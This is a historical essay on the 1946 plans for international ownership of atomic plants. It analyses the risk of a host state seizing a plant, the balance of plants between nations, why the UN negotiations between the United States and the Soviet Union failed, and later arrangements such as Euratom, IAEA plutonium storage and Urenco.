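The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now publishes its own estimates, which it uses to decide how quickly its inspectors need to detect a diversion. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary gives the current figures. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

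The agency's conversion times depend on the material's form when the state takes it. The last column of the table matches each form to something a host might have seized under the 1946 plan.

| Form of the material | IAEA conversion time | Equivalent under the 1946 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | Finished stock |
| Pure compounds of either, or unused fuel containing plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks | Recent output of a plant |
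| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Fuel inside a running reactor |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | Denatured uranium |

These times are much shorter than a year, but the IAEA counts only the time needed to make the metal parts of a bomb, not transport or final assembly. It assumes that all the necessary workshops exist, that the state has practised with dummy parts, and that the state has already built and tested everything in the bomb except the fissile material. The agency's older inspection rules assumed that it could never rule out such preparations in any country. By contrast, when the consultants estimated how long it would take to misuse a power reactor, they counted building weapons plants among the steps that came afterwards.

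For a planned seizure, the agency's assumption is more realistic. A government that meant to take a plant in the spring could spend the previous year on explosives, detonators and machine tools. The 1946 plan would have forbidden this work too, but a few workshops are much easier to hide than a mine or a separation plant. The seizure would then be the last step before production rather than the first sign of a program, and conversion would take weeks from that point.

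With the modern figures in the formula, the 1946 estimate is still roughly right for a large arsenal built from an empty plant. At 8 kg a bomb, 20 bombs need 160 kg. A plant making 10 kg a month takes 16 months to produce this, and conversion adds up to three weeks. The shorter conversion time hardly matters because production takes nearly all of the time. But the host would have the 8 kg for its first bomb after about 24 days and could finish the metal parts one to three weeks later. If it had seized a stock of plutonium metal, it could have the parts for its first bomb within ten days and make the rest as fast as its workshops allowed.

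Eight kilograms per bomb may also be too high a figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that substantially lower quantities could significantly affect the estimated conversion times. It reproduces figures from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, for the weapon-grade plutonium in a 20-kiloton bomb, which has roughly the yield of the one dropped on Nagasaki. A state with low technical capability would need 6 kg, and one with high capability only 3 kg. At 3 kg a bomb, the host in the original example needs 60 kg for 20 bombs. It would take eight months to produce that much if it started with no stock, and it would need no production at all if it started with 60 kg. Any stock limit the Authority set in kilograms would therefore have become looser every time someone designed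 a bomb that needed less plutonium.

The IAEA's present figures support the scientists' April 1946 statement on denaturing for uranium but not for plutonium. The agency estimates that a state would need three to twelve months to turn uranium enriched below 20 per cent into bomb parts, which fits the statement fairly well given that the agency assumes the enrichment plant already exists. It treats all plutonium in ordinary use as directly usable in a bomb, exempting only plutonium that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238. The consultants had intended to lease denatured plutonium to states for their own power reactors. By the agency's figures, a government could turn unused fuel containing it into bomb parts in one to three weeks, without seizing anything from the Authority's plants.

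## Where would the plants have stood, and who would have decided?

A seizure would leave other states only briefly behind if they had similar plants and stocks to take over, so someone had to decide which countries would host them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the charter include a systematic plan for locating the Authority's stockpiles, refineries, separation plants and reactors, rather than leaving the choice to the Authority's managers. Governments would then know before signing where the dangerous plants would go, and the Authority could not later upset the balance through ordinary business decisions.

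### Security before electricity

The charter's plan would settle which countries got a dangerous plant, and security would count for more than economic need. The host government would then choose the site within its borders, so it could put the plant near a city or an industrial district that was short of power. The Authority would either deliver electricity at the bus bar, the point where a power station's output enters the grid, or supply steam and let the host generate the electricity. Either way, the host would decide who received the power. The charter would also set principles for a fair price.

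The consultants suggested that countries bid for the safer reactors, which states could run under licence. Countries with little coal, oil or water power would offer more because they lacked cheap alternatives. But roughly half the world's atomic power would still have come from the dangerous plants, whose locations would have been chosen on strategic rather than economic grounds.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* leaves open how to place plants where people most needed the power while keeping the balance between nations, and how an international agency would dispose of vast amounts of electricity inside a national economy. The consultants also wanted the Authority to consider political and social conditions that might make a plant hard to control. That would have steered plants away from closed and suspicious countries such as the Soviet Union, where they were most needed to maintain a balance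 with the United States.

### What had to be equal

The consultants wanted a balance "among nations" but did not say which nations. They promised that none of the major powers would need to feel insecure, which suggests that they had mainly those powers in mind. The United Nations already had more than fifty members, and building a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge or Hanford in each was never realistic. Most countries would therefore have had no plant and would have depended on the countries that did.

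The consultants also did not choose a unit of measurement. Negotiators could have counted plants, monthly output or stocks of fissile material, and these measures would often have ranked hosts differently. For example, host A might have two small plants that together make 10 kg of material a month, and a stock of 60 kg, while host B has one large plant that makes 20 kg a month, and no stock. Host A would be ahead in plants and stock, and host B in output.

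Both hosts would have 20 bombs after eight months, so they are equal by that standard. But A would have its first five sooner, after two months rather than three and a half, and B would reach 40 sooner, after 14 months rather than 20. A government that feared a sudden threat would want equal stocks, while one that feared a long war would care more about equal output. To satisfy both, the charter would have had to equalise stocks and output separately in every host state, and keep them equal as the industry grew.

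Even kilograms would have been a poor measure of the balance between countries, because a bomb needs much more uranium-235 than plutonium. Negotiators would have had to count how many bombs each country's material could make. In 1946 the Americans and a few of their allies kept secret how much of each material a bomb needed, so the Soviet government would have had to judge a proposed balance partly on the Americans' word.

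Even with equal plants, the hosts would also have differed in experience and could have had very different chances of keeping their plants in a war. The United States had thousands of people who had already built and run such plants. Each host would have chosen its own site, so the Soviet Union could have put its plants deep inland, while a small country's plants would have been within easy reach of a neighbour's army.

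### Equal states and unequal alliances

The table compares two ways the charter could have divided total output if it had put dangerous plants only in the five countries with permanent seats on the Security Council. The first gives each country the same share. The second gives a Western alliance the same share as the Soviet Union and treats China as neutral.

| Host state | Equal shares for each state | Equal shares for each side |
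|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 13% |
| Britain | 20% | 13% |
| France | 20% | 13% |
| Soviet Union | 20% | 40% |
| China | 20% | 20% |
| United States, Britain and France together | 60% | 40% |

If each state received an equal share of the output, the three Western countries together would have a majority and three times as much as the Soviet Union. Dividing the output equally between the two sides would instead give the Soviet Union three times as much as the United States, which the US Senate would have been very unlikely to approve.

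Neither division would have stayed balanced. China's new communist government allied itself with the Soviet Union in 1950, and the two together would have had 40 per cent of output under the first rule and 60 per cent under the second. A government can change sides in a few months, but the Authority would have needed years to build plants elsewhere.

An alliance with most of the plants could have outproduced a single host that seized its own. But the Soviet government had to consider that the Western hosts might seize theirs together. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an American analysis of the negotiations, describes the Soviet veto as a reassurance against the "usually hostile majority" in the Security Council. If each state had had an equal share of the plants, that majority would have had most of the world's capacity to make bombs as well as most of the votes.

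### Dispersal and quotas at the United Nations

In its first report, in December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission defined seizure as the open removal of declared peaceful activities from the agency's effective authority. Its scientific committee ranked stocks of concentrated nuclear fuel as the most dangerous thing to lose, because the host could make weapons from them soonest and in fairly small plants. The plants that produced the fuel came next. A seized mine would help only a state that also had such a plant.

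The committee recommended wide geographical dispersal of plants and stocks, with stocks no larger than operations required, so that a single seizure would be less likely to capture a large quantity. Dispersal is a weaker requirement than strategic balance. If the Authority had put eight of ten equal plants in eight Western countries, one in the Soviet Union and one in Poland, the plants would have been widely dispersed, since no host could seize more than a tenth of the total. But the Western countries together would have had four times the capacity of the other two. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture slides, lists dispersal among the 1946 plan's key concepts as a way to deter atomic war, but while dispersal could deter a single host, it could not deter an alliance with most of the plants.

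The Commission called its study of seizure preliminary and the main questions political. It accepted that technical measures were unlikely to stop a nation bent on aggression, though they might reduce what it gained. It listed for later study whether to provide for damaging or destroying plants before a host could seize them. If this had worked reliably, strategic balance would have mattered much less, because the host would have seized only a ruined plant. But the agency would have needed some means of destroying a major power station on the host's territory, and a false alarm could have cut off a city's electricity. Few governments would have welcomed such a plant, especially if they already suspected the agency of serving their enemies.

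The American proposals of 1946 had mentioned quotas, which could turn a general promise of balance into figures. A quota might fix how much ore the agency took from each country, or how much nuclear fuel it made and stored there. Quotas became a large subject. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists more than twenty pages on ore and nuclear fuel quotas in the second report, of September 1947. It also has an entry for the supremacy of "one nation or group of nations", citing the second report and the third, of May 1948. The Commission had evidently noticed that a balance between single states might not be enough.

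It did not settle the figures. According to a United Nations summary record, a speaker in the General Assembly's First Committee complained that there was still no solution on where plants should go or how to distribute quotas. Agreement was difficult because, under any formula, each government would have known how much bomb material it and its rivals would have within reach if the system collapsed.

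Under the majority's plan, quotas would have determined where an international owner produced and stored its material, but Andrei Vyshinsky, who spoke for the Soviet Union in the Assembly, wanted them to limit how much each national owner could have. He argued that an equitable distribution of raw materials and atomic fuel among countries would make international ownership unnecessary, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1949, available from the National Library of New Zealand. Equal national quotas might have produced a rough balance, but they would have made inspection difficult again, because each state would have had lawful fuel and plants of its own.

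### Who would have controlled Soviet industry?

The National Library of New Zealand paper summarises Vyshinsky's three objections to international ownership. He thought that it denied the sovereignty of states, that inspection would give American commanders a map of Soviet military targets, and that the control agency "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries". The third objection, which was economic, followed fairly directly from the siting rules. If atomic power became important to industry, a body in which the Soviet Union was outnumbered would decide, on strategic grounds, how much of it Soviet industry could have.

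Even an Authority that was not hostile to the Soviet Union might have refused it a plant. Suppose the Soviet Union and the United States each had one plant of the same size, and the Soviet Union wanted a second to power new factories. To keep the balance, the Authority would have had to build a second plant in the United States too, but Americans had plenty of coal and oil and might not have wanted it. The Authority would then have had to refuse the Soviet request, build an unwanted plant in America, or accept an imbalance. The host's right to choose the site would not have resolved the dispute, which was over the number of plants.

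The Soviet Union and India both objected. Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, the Indian delegate, proposed that the Assembly approve the majority's plan "in substance", but said India could not accept international ownership of the raw materials for atomic energy.

The best-known Western version came from the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett in 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize. His book, *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, appeared in America as *Fear, War, and the Bomb*, and *P.M.S. Blackett* (Fowler, 1949) summarised and answered it for an American audience. In Blackett's account, the United States wanted an authority that would site plants mainly for strategic reasons and put each country's industrial needs second, while the Soviet Union would accept no obstacle to catching up with America in atomic energy. Each state's proposal suited its own interests, and neither state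 could accept the other's.

Blackett also thought the Americans greatly overrated the bomb. He pointed out that more than a million tons of ordinary bombs had fallen on Germany without causing a decisive collapse in morale or production, and he counted one atomic bomb as equal to two thousand tons of ordinary explosive. By that measure, matching the campaign would have taken 500 atomic bombs. At 6 kg a bomb, a plant making 10 kg a month would need 25 years to supply them. If Blackett was right, a state that seized a plant would have gained little from it for a long time, and the Soviet Union would have been giving up control of its power industry for protection against a modest danger.

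This was the weakest part of Blackett's case. The bombing of Germany lasted several years, so factories had time to recover and move, whereas a few dozen atomic bombs could destroy as many cities in a day. Fowler expected atomic bombing to be far more effective than Blackett allowed. He also found it hard to believe that the American plan was meant to control other countries' industrial energy. Yet he thought his own government had been wrong to refuse any essential change to its plan and to insist on keeping its secrets until it was satisfied with the safeguards.

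Blackett suggested adopting the Soviet proposal first and bringing in much of the American plan later, as the Soviet Union caught up. That would have removed the economic grievance, but international ownership, and with it any custody, would have begun only after the Soviet Union had learned to build and run every kind of dangerous plant.

Defenders of the American plan could point out that hosts would choose the sites and distribute the power, and that states would run the safer reactors themselves. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had also said in its first report that the agency should interfere "as little as necessary" with national economic plans. These protections were a reasonable answer to the charge that foreigners would manage the Soviet economy from day to day, but not to the complaint about quantity, because the agency could have respected them all and still refused a second plant.

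Nobody knew how much that refusal would have cost. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948, in an article reposted as *foreign affairs international control* (2023), that the cost and usefulness of atomic power would take a long time to establish. Even *Atomic Power and Economic Development* (1949), an article criticising Blackett in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, conceded that its authors did not clearly understand how regional economies develop. Atomic power grew slowly. The first Soviet atomic power station opened at Obninsk in 1954 and produced only about five megawatts. A strategic limit would probably have cost Soviet industry little for a decade or more, but nobody could have promised Moscow that in 1946.

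Gromyko had told a subcommittee of the Commission in July 1946 that the Security Council should carry out all decisions on the control of atomic energy. His government could have used its veto there to block a new plant in another country, but not to make the other members approve one in the Soviet Union. To guarantee that approval, the treaty would have had to entitle each country to a certain amount of atomic power, and a larger entitlement would have allowed a host country to seize more bomb material.

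## Why was the plan never adopted?

Negotiators at the United Nations never got as far as choosing sites for international plants. They disagreed from the first week about who would punish a state that broke the agreement and when the United States would give up its bombs. They had settled neither question by 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

### Baruch's changes

President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch on 18 March 1946, two days after the date on the consultants' report. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune in finance and had advised presidents of both parties, but he knew little about atomic energy. Truman needed someone the Senate trusted. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he had given a written assurance that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without Congress's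 consent.

Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a plan that others had already published. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to keep working under him, partly so that they would be free to criticise him. He kept most of their plan anyway. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, his one major change concerned enforcement. The consultants had avoided the subject because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

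The group had considered the possibility of a seizure in private. Wu quotes one member, who imagined one in a country called Ruritania. The ruler sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff and needs about a year to make a bomb. When the other member countries get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, they go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft attack the seized plant first.

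Baruch thought this left too much to chance. He estimated that the plan would give three months to a year of warning, and he wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance. Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed fixing penalties. Lilienthal granted that their plan was only a warning device but argued that no plan could give absolute security. Baruch went to Truman, who approved the penalties and agreed that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. Baruch also dropped compulsory international ownership of mines from the plan.

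Baruch's penalties changed how the plan would deter a seizure. Under the consultants' version, if one state seized its plants, the other host states could respond by taking over the plants on their own soil. Baruch still wanted plants spread around the world, but he relied mainly on punishment by the Security Council. This protected the Soviet Union less well, because it could expect to lose most votes on who deserved punishment, whereas it could have used a plant on its own territory without other governments' consent.

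### Two proposals in June 1946

Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946, at the first meeting of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, and the treaty would fix penalties for five offences, including the seizure of a plant. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

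In the same speech, Baruch said that a state starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, he said, a state that seized one might make a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had expected that a state would need about a year to make enough bombs to affect a war. Baruch's 12 months was for a single bomb, and he added that presumably nobody would start a war with only one. By his figures, other states might have had longer to respond than the consultants thought, but he used the 12-month estimate to argue that there would be no time for debate.

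Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on 19 June. A cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), summarises his draft convention. States would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing stocks within three months of signing. Two committees would work on exchanging scientific information and on methods of control. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. At the same meeting, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported the American approach, though the Canadian delegate suggested leaving procedural questions such as the veto until later.

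Baruch and Gromyko disagreed mainly about whether control or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted control first, while Gromyko wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before any system of control existed. Since only the United States had bombs, Gromyko's first step would have required very little of the Soviet Union. Truman told reporters on 20 June that he endorsed all of Baruch's provisions, according to the Truman Library (1946).

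### From the first vote to the end of the Commission

In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The Commission then asked its scientists whether control was technically possible. In October they reported that they saw no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet member accepted this only as a hypothetical conclusion, because most of the information came from the Americans and he considered it incomplete.

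Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, and the Commission adopted its first report on 30 December. Peter Kihss, who covered the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the result a triumph for the American plan (*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The ten states in favour were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands.

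| Date | Body | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Adopt the first report | 10–0; Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| September 1947 | Atomic Energy Commission | Adopt the second report | 10–1; Soviet Union against, Poland abstained |
| June 1948 | Security Council | Approve all three reports | Soviet veto |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the majority's plan | 40–6, with 4 abstentions |
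| June 1949 | The Commission's working committee | Stop work until the main powers find a basis for agreement | 8–2; Egypt abstained |

These majorities had little practical value. The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Assembly's resolutions were not binding. In any case, the plan needed Soviet consent, because the Authority could not have surveyed uranium or built plants in the Soviet Union without it.

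By 1948 the Americans were mainly seeking a public endorsement. A State Department telegram of 11 June that year set out what to do if the Soviet Union vetoed the reports. A friendly member would move to send them to the General Assembly, and the United States would argue that the motion was procedural and so could not be vetoed.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. A month later, the six powers that had been looking for common ground reported that their differences were fundamental, according to an American government chronology available from ICAAD, an advocacy group. The Assembly suspended the Commission's work that November. On 11 January 1952 it replaced the Commission with a Disarmament Commission, which also took over the work on conventional weapons, as Security Council Report's *A/RES/502 (VI)* records.

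### The transition

Both sides could describe a world without national bombs but could not agree on how to reach it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had treated this as a secondary problem. It separated the steps that had to follow a set order from those that governments could arrange as they liked. Control of uranium and thorium had to come first, but governments could negotiate when the United States would hand over almost everything that made it strong, including its bombs, plants and stocks of fissile material. According to the report, the timing might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect how well it worked.

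That was a mistake because the plan depended on strategic balance, and the schedule determined which states had plants to fall back on and for how long.

Transferring legal ownership would not have solved this. Even if the Authority had taken over Hanford on the first day, the plant would still have been surrounded by Americans who knew how to run it. The consultants could therefore assure their country that a breakdown would leave it "in a favorable position".

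The table follows one sequence of stages consistent with the report. For each stage, it lists what each government could have used if the agreement had collapsed then.

| Stage reached | Available to the United States | Available to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | Bombs, plants, stocks and trained staff | Its own unfinished program |
| Authority controls the world's ore | The same, with better knowledge of Soviet deposits | An unfinished program without a lawful supply of ore |
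| Authority owns the American plants and has dismantled the bombs | Plants, stocks and trained staff | Little more than before |
| Authority is building plants abroad | The same | Unfinished plants |
| Balance complete | Plants and stocks | Similar plants and stocks |

The Soviet Union would have been worse off in the second row than in the first, because it would have had to give up its own program while the Americans still had bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected to this in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his comparison with a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Wallace complained that the United States wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

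Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey of Soviet resources as a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn the results and then abandon the process with little to lose. The survey also had a practical purpose, because the whole plan depended on control of the ore. Even a negotiator who wanted to be generous to the Soviet Union would have found it hard to postpone the survey for long.

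The Soviet government also had reason to doubt that the later stages would come. The United States promised to give up its bombs once safeguards made all the participating states secure, but it set no date. Under the majority's plan, the Commission would declare when each stage was complete, and it had regularly split ten to two or ten to one in favour of the American position.

The officials on Acheson's committee had their own reasons for going slowly. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Vannevar Bush argued that if the United States gave up its bombs in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. Acheson saw the stages partly as a test of good faith. If other governments cheated in the first stage, the United States would go no further. Groves wanted the report to show where Americans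 would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

The consultants had not wanted to discuss stages. According to Wu, they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan, but agreed to write the section because they expected someone else to do it if they refused. They meant their assurance about a "favorable position" for American readers, but Soviet officials could read it too.

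A faster schedule would have reassured the Soviet Union but alarmed the Americans. Baruch estimated that a country with no plants might need several years to make a bomb, while a country that seized a finished plant might need only 12 months. On any schedule, a plant in the Urals that protected the Soviet government against an American seizure would therefore also have given it a much quicker route to a bomb.

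Negotiators could at least have made the stages overlap. In December 1945 Byrnes took a proposal to Moscow that let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. It left out key passages on stages, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. Overlapping stages would have shortened the period in which only one side had plants, but they would also have given each government less time to find out whether the other was cheating.

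Gromyko's order had a different weakness. The Americans would have dismantled their bombs but kept the fissile material from them, because his convention did not provide for anyone else to take it. By the IAEA figures given earlier, a prepared state could turn that material back into bomb parts in days. The same problem came up in 1947, when a proposed Soviet amendment on destroying weapons left out their nuclear fuel. The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real issue, and the Commission could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

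The Soviet Union's proposed ban would have delayed American reconstitution by only weeks, so it would have given Moscow less security than Soviet speeches implied. Its main advantages for Moscow were political. It would have ended the American claim to a lawful monopoly and kept foreign inspectors out for the time being.

### Why the talks failed

Newspapers at the time gave most attention to the veto. It was a strange issue for the Americans to insist on, since they had wanted a veto themselves when governments negotiated the UN Charter in 1945, so that the Security Council could not send American forces into action without their consent.

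Giving up the veto would also have added little to anyone's security. Wallace pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, even to declare war, whatever the Security Council did. Acheson made a similar criticism. Even the American delegation reminded the Commission that the Charter allowed self-defence against an armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might define "attack" to include some of the preparations for one. A veto could have denied the other states the Council's approval and given hesitant governments an excuse to do nothing, but it could not have stopped them from taking over plants on their own soil.

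Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on these negotiations at the State Department, thought that Baruch missed a chance to bargain. The Soviet Union was willing to let the control body take some decisions by majority vote. Wu, following Bechhoefer, dates this offer to a 1947 amendment, after Baruch had resigned. But Kihss reports that Gromyko made much the same offer at the meeting of 30 December 1946, which Baruch attended. Baruch would have given up little by exploring it. But the offer covered the daily work of inspection and left the Soviet veto over punishment in place.

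Soviet secrecy was a more serious obstacle. The Soviet delegates accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but refused to have inspectors permanently stationed in their country. Under custody, foreign engineers would have lived beside the plants and run them, and foreign geologists would have travelled through regions closed even to most Soviet citizens. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any system open enough to satisfy the Americans would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. The economic objection to international ownership, discussed earlier, gave Moscow another reason to keep the Authority out.

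Stalin had also launched a crash program to build his own bomb in August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished their report, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Holloway examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not address international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control and special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it two days later. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had already complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense".

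Holloway concludes that the two men prepared the Soviet position with great care, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He also quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's recollection is consistent with when the Soviet bomb program began. It is weaker evidence of how Stalin would have responded to a better offer, since any Soviet leader would probably have started a program while a rival had a monopoly, and the cables all date from after Baruch's speech.

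American leaders were not eager for an agreement either. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. The same month, the American military tested atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by then the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The American arsenal was also smaller than most officials thought. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman did not know the real number.

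According to Bechhoefer, American forces had shrunk so much by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". If Stalin had accepted, Truman would have had to ask the Senate to ratify a treaty that many of his own military advisers opposed. Because the Soviet Union refused, nobody found out whether the United States would have carried out its own plan.

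Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. Joseph Lieberman was more hopeful in *The Scorpion and the Tarantula*, his 1970 history of the negotiations. According to Wu, Lieberman argued that the Soviet Union wanted to control Eastern Europe because it feared another invasion, and that it feared foreign inspectors for much the same reason. Stalin might therefore have conceded something on inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence.

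Wu comments that nobody can prove or disprove this. Zaidi and Dafoe make the stronger argument, partly because they could use Soviet evidence unavailable to Lieberman. Lieberman's bargain might have eased Soviet fears about inspectors, but the Soviet Union would still have had to wait years for its plants, and the US Senate would have had to accept both the atomic treaty and Soviet rule over half of Europe.

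The transition was probably not the only serious obstacle, because the two governments still did not agree after the Soviet test of August 1949. Each side then had its own plants, so an Authority could in principle have taken them over where they stood, without a long period in which only the Americans had any. The comparison with the earlier situation is imperfect, however. The United States now had more than 100 bombs, while the Soviet Union had only just tested its first. Both countries had also been producing fissile material in secret, and neither could easily have verified that the other had handed over all of it.

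The negotiations are evidence of how hard it is to introduce custody when one state already has all the plants and its main rival has none. States that started with similar plants, or agreed on custody before any of them had built one, would avoid that problem. They would still have to let foreigners run some of the most sensitive plants on their territory, which the Soviet Union refused to do both before and after it had the bomb. Because the Authority never owned a plant, the negotiations provide no evidence about how quickly other governments would have noticed a host seizing one or whether they would have acted.

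## Which later arrangements put plants or materials under shared ownership?

Since the talks failed, governments have tried parts of the Authority's design on a smaller scale. They usually wanted cheap fuel or better relations with a neighbour, and few planned for a seizure. Their choices still help to separate shared ownership of dangerous plants from a balanced distribution of those plants between countries, two ideas that the 1946 plan combined.

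### Coal, steel and Euratom

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951, and the Community began work the next year.

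Schuman's argument resembled the one about uranium, since a country needs coal and steel both to prosper and to rearm. But the Community left the mines and steelworks in place, and their existing owners kept and ran them. The High Authority could fine companies, lend them money, review their investment plans and set production quotas in a crisis. A German government that wanted to rearm would not have needed to seize the Ruhr steelworks, because they were already on its soil, with German managers and workers. Other members would probably have noticed that it was diverting steel, but calling war "materially impossible" was an exaggeration. The peace that followed is weak evidence that the design worked, because American troops in Germany and a shared fear of the Soviet Union also discouraged war.

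The same six countries went further with nuclear material when they founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns all the fissile material that its inspection system covers, but whoever holds the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption". The Community records the material's value in a special account, and the holder bears any gain or loss. Plants remain under each country's ordinary property law.

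A Belgian power company may have plutonium in its used fuel that legally belongs to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), but the company stores the fuel on its own site. If the Belgian government seized the plutonium, it would gain all of it, and the only international staff it would have to expel would be visiting inspectors. Euratom's legal title might help it in court. Euratom also did not stop its members from making bombs. Its treaty exempts material for defence, and France, a member, tested its first bomb in 1960.

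### International plutonium storage

The IAEA, also founded in 1957, has some of the Authority's powers but has never used them all. Its statute allows it to acquire plants, keep fissile material in its own depots and employ guards. It must protect this material against "forcible seizure" and must not let large amounts build up in any one country or region. The limit on build-up is close to the dispersal that the UN Commission's scientists recommended in 1946, which is a weaker requirement than strategic balance. Members decide whether to offer the agency material, and they may keep what they offer in their own storage.

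Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA Statute lets the agency require a country to deposit any plutonium it extracts from used reactor fuel beyond what it needs for research or its reactors. The agency must return the plutonium when the country has a peaceful use for it. This power applies only to material under the agency's safeguards. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor. Three years later, a study described in the IAEA Bulletin suggested that it might be time to start using the power.

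An expert group began work on a plutonium storage scheme in December 1978. De Montmollin (1983) recounts in *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* that the group spent three years on a single design and then split. Turrentine (1983), an American arms control official, complained in *International Plutonium Storage* that some participants "broke ranks".

The group's members disagreed mainly about who could hold up a withdrawal. Under the original scheme, a country that wanted some of its plutonium back, for example to make fuel, would have told the IAEA how it meant to use it. The agency would have returned the plutonium promptly if satisfied, and tracked it until it went into a reactor. Some developing countries wanted each state to decide for itself how much was surplus and to get it back on request, with only ordinary inspections afterwards. Three other countries responded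 with a stricter scheme, in which the agency would assess the planned use first and could refer disputes to an advisory board. The group forwarded all three schemes without recommending any, and none took effect.

The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), by experts from 26 countries, attributes this and similar failures mainly to disagreement over the conditions for taking part. Countries also built fewer nuclear power stations than forecast, so the fear of a large trade in plutonium faded.

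Even the strictest scheme would have done little to delay a host that seized a store. The group thought it impracticable and needlessly expensive for the IAEA to build its own stores, so it planned to use existing reprocessing and fuel plants. A junior British minister told Parliament that Britain expected to store only plutonium from reprocessing in Britain (Hansard, *plutonium storage*). The plutonium would mostly have stayed where it was. The depositing state would still have owned it, and the IAEA would have supervised deposits and withdrawals. A host that broke in would have obtained separated plutonium, which a prepared state could turn into bomb parts within three weeks, by the agency's present figures. Using existing plants would also have fitted badly with the Statute's rule on dispersal, because the 1977 study forecast that production would be concentrated in Western Europe.

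### Urenco and Eurodif

Governments had more success with jointly owned enrichment plants, where they could share the cost of a difficult technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges, machines that separate the heavier atoms by spinning uranium gas. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities share the rest. An international management runs the company, while a joint committee of the three governments decides on safeguards, technology transfers, suitable customers and sites for major plants.

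Urenco has enrichment plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, and later added one in New Mexico. The first German-owned capacity went to Almelo because an enrichment plant in Germany was politically too sensitive at the time. The partners began with equal stakes in each plant, then let the host country hold two-thirds and later 90 per cent, before returning to a single company.

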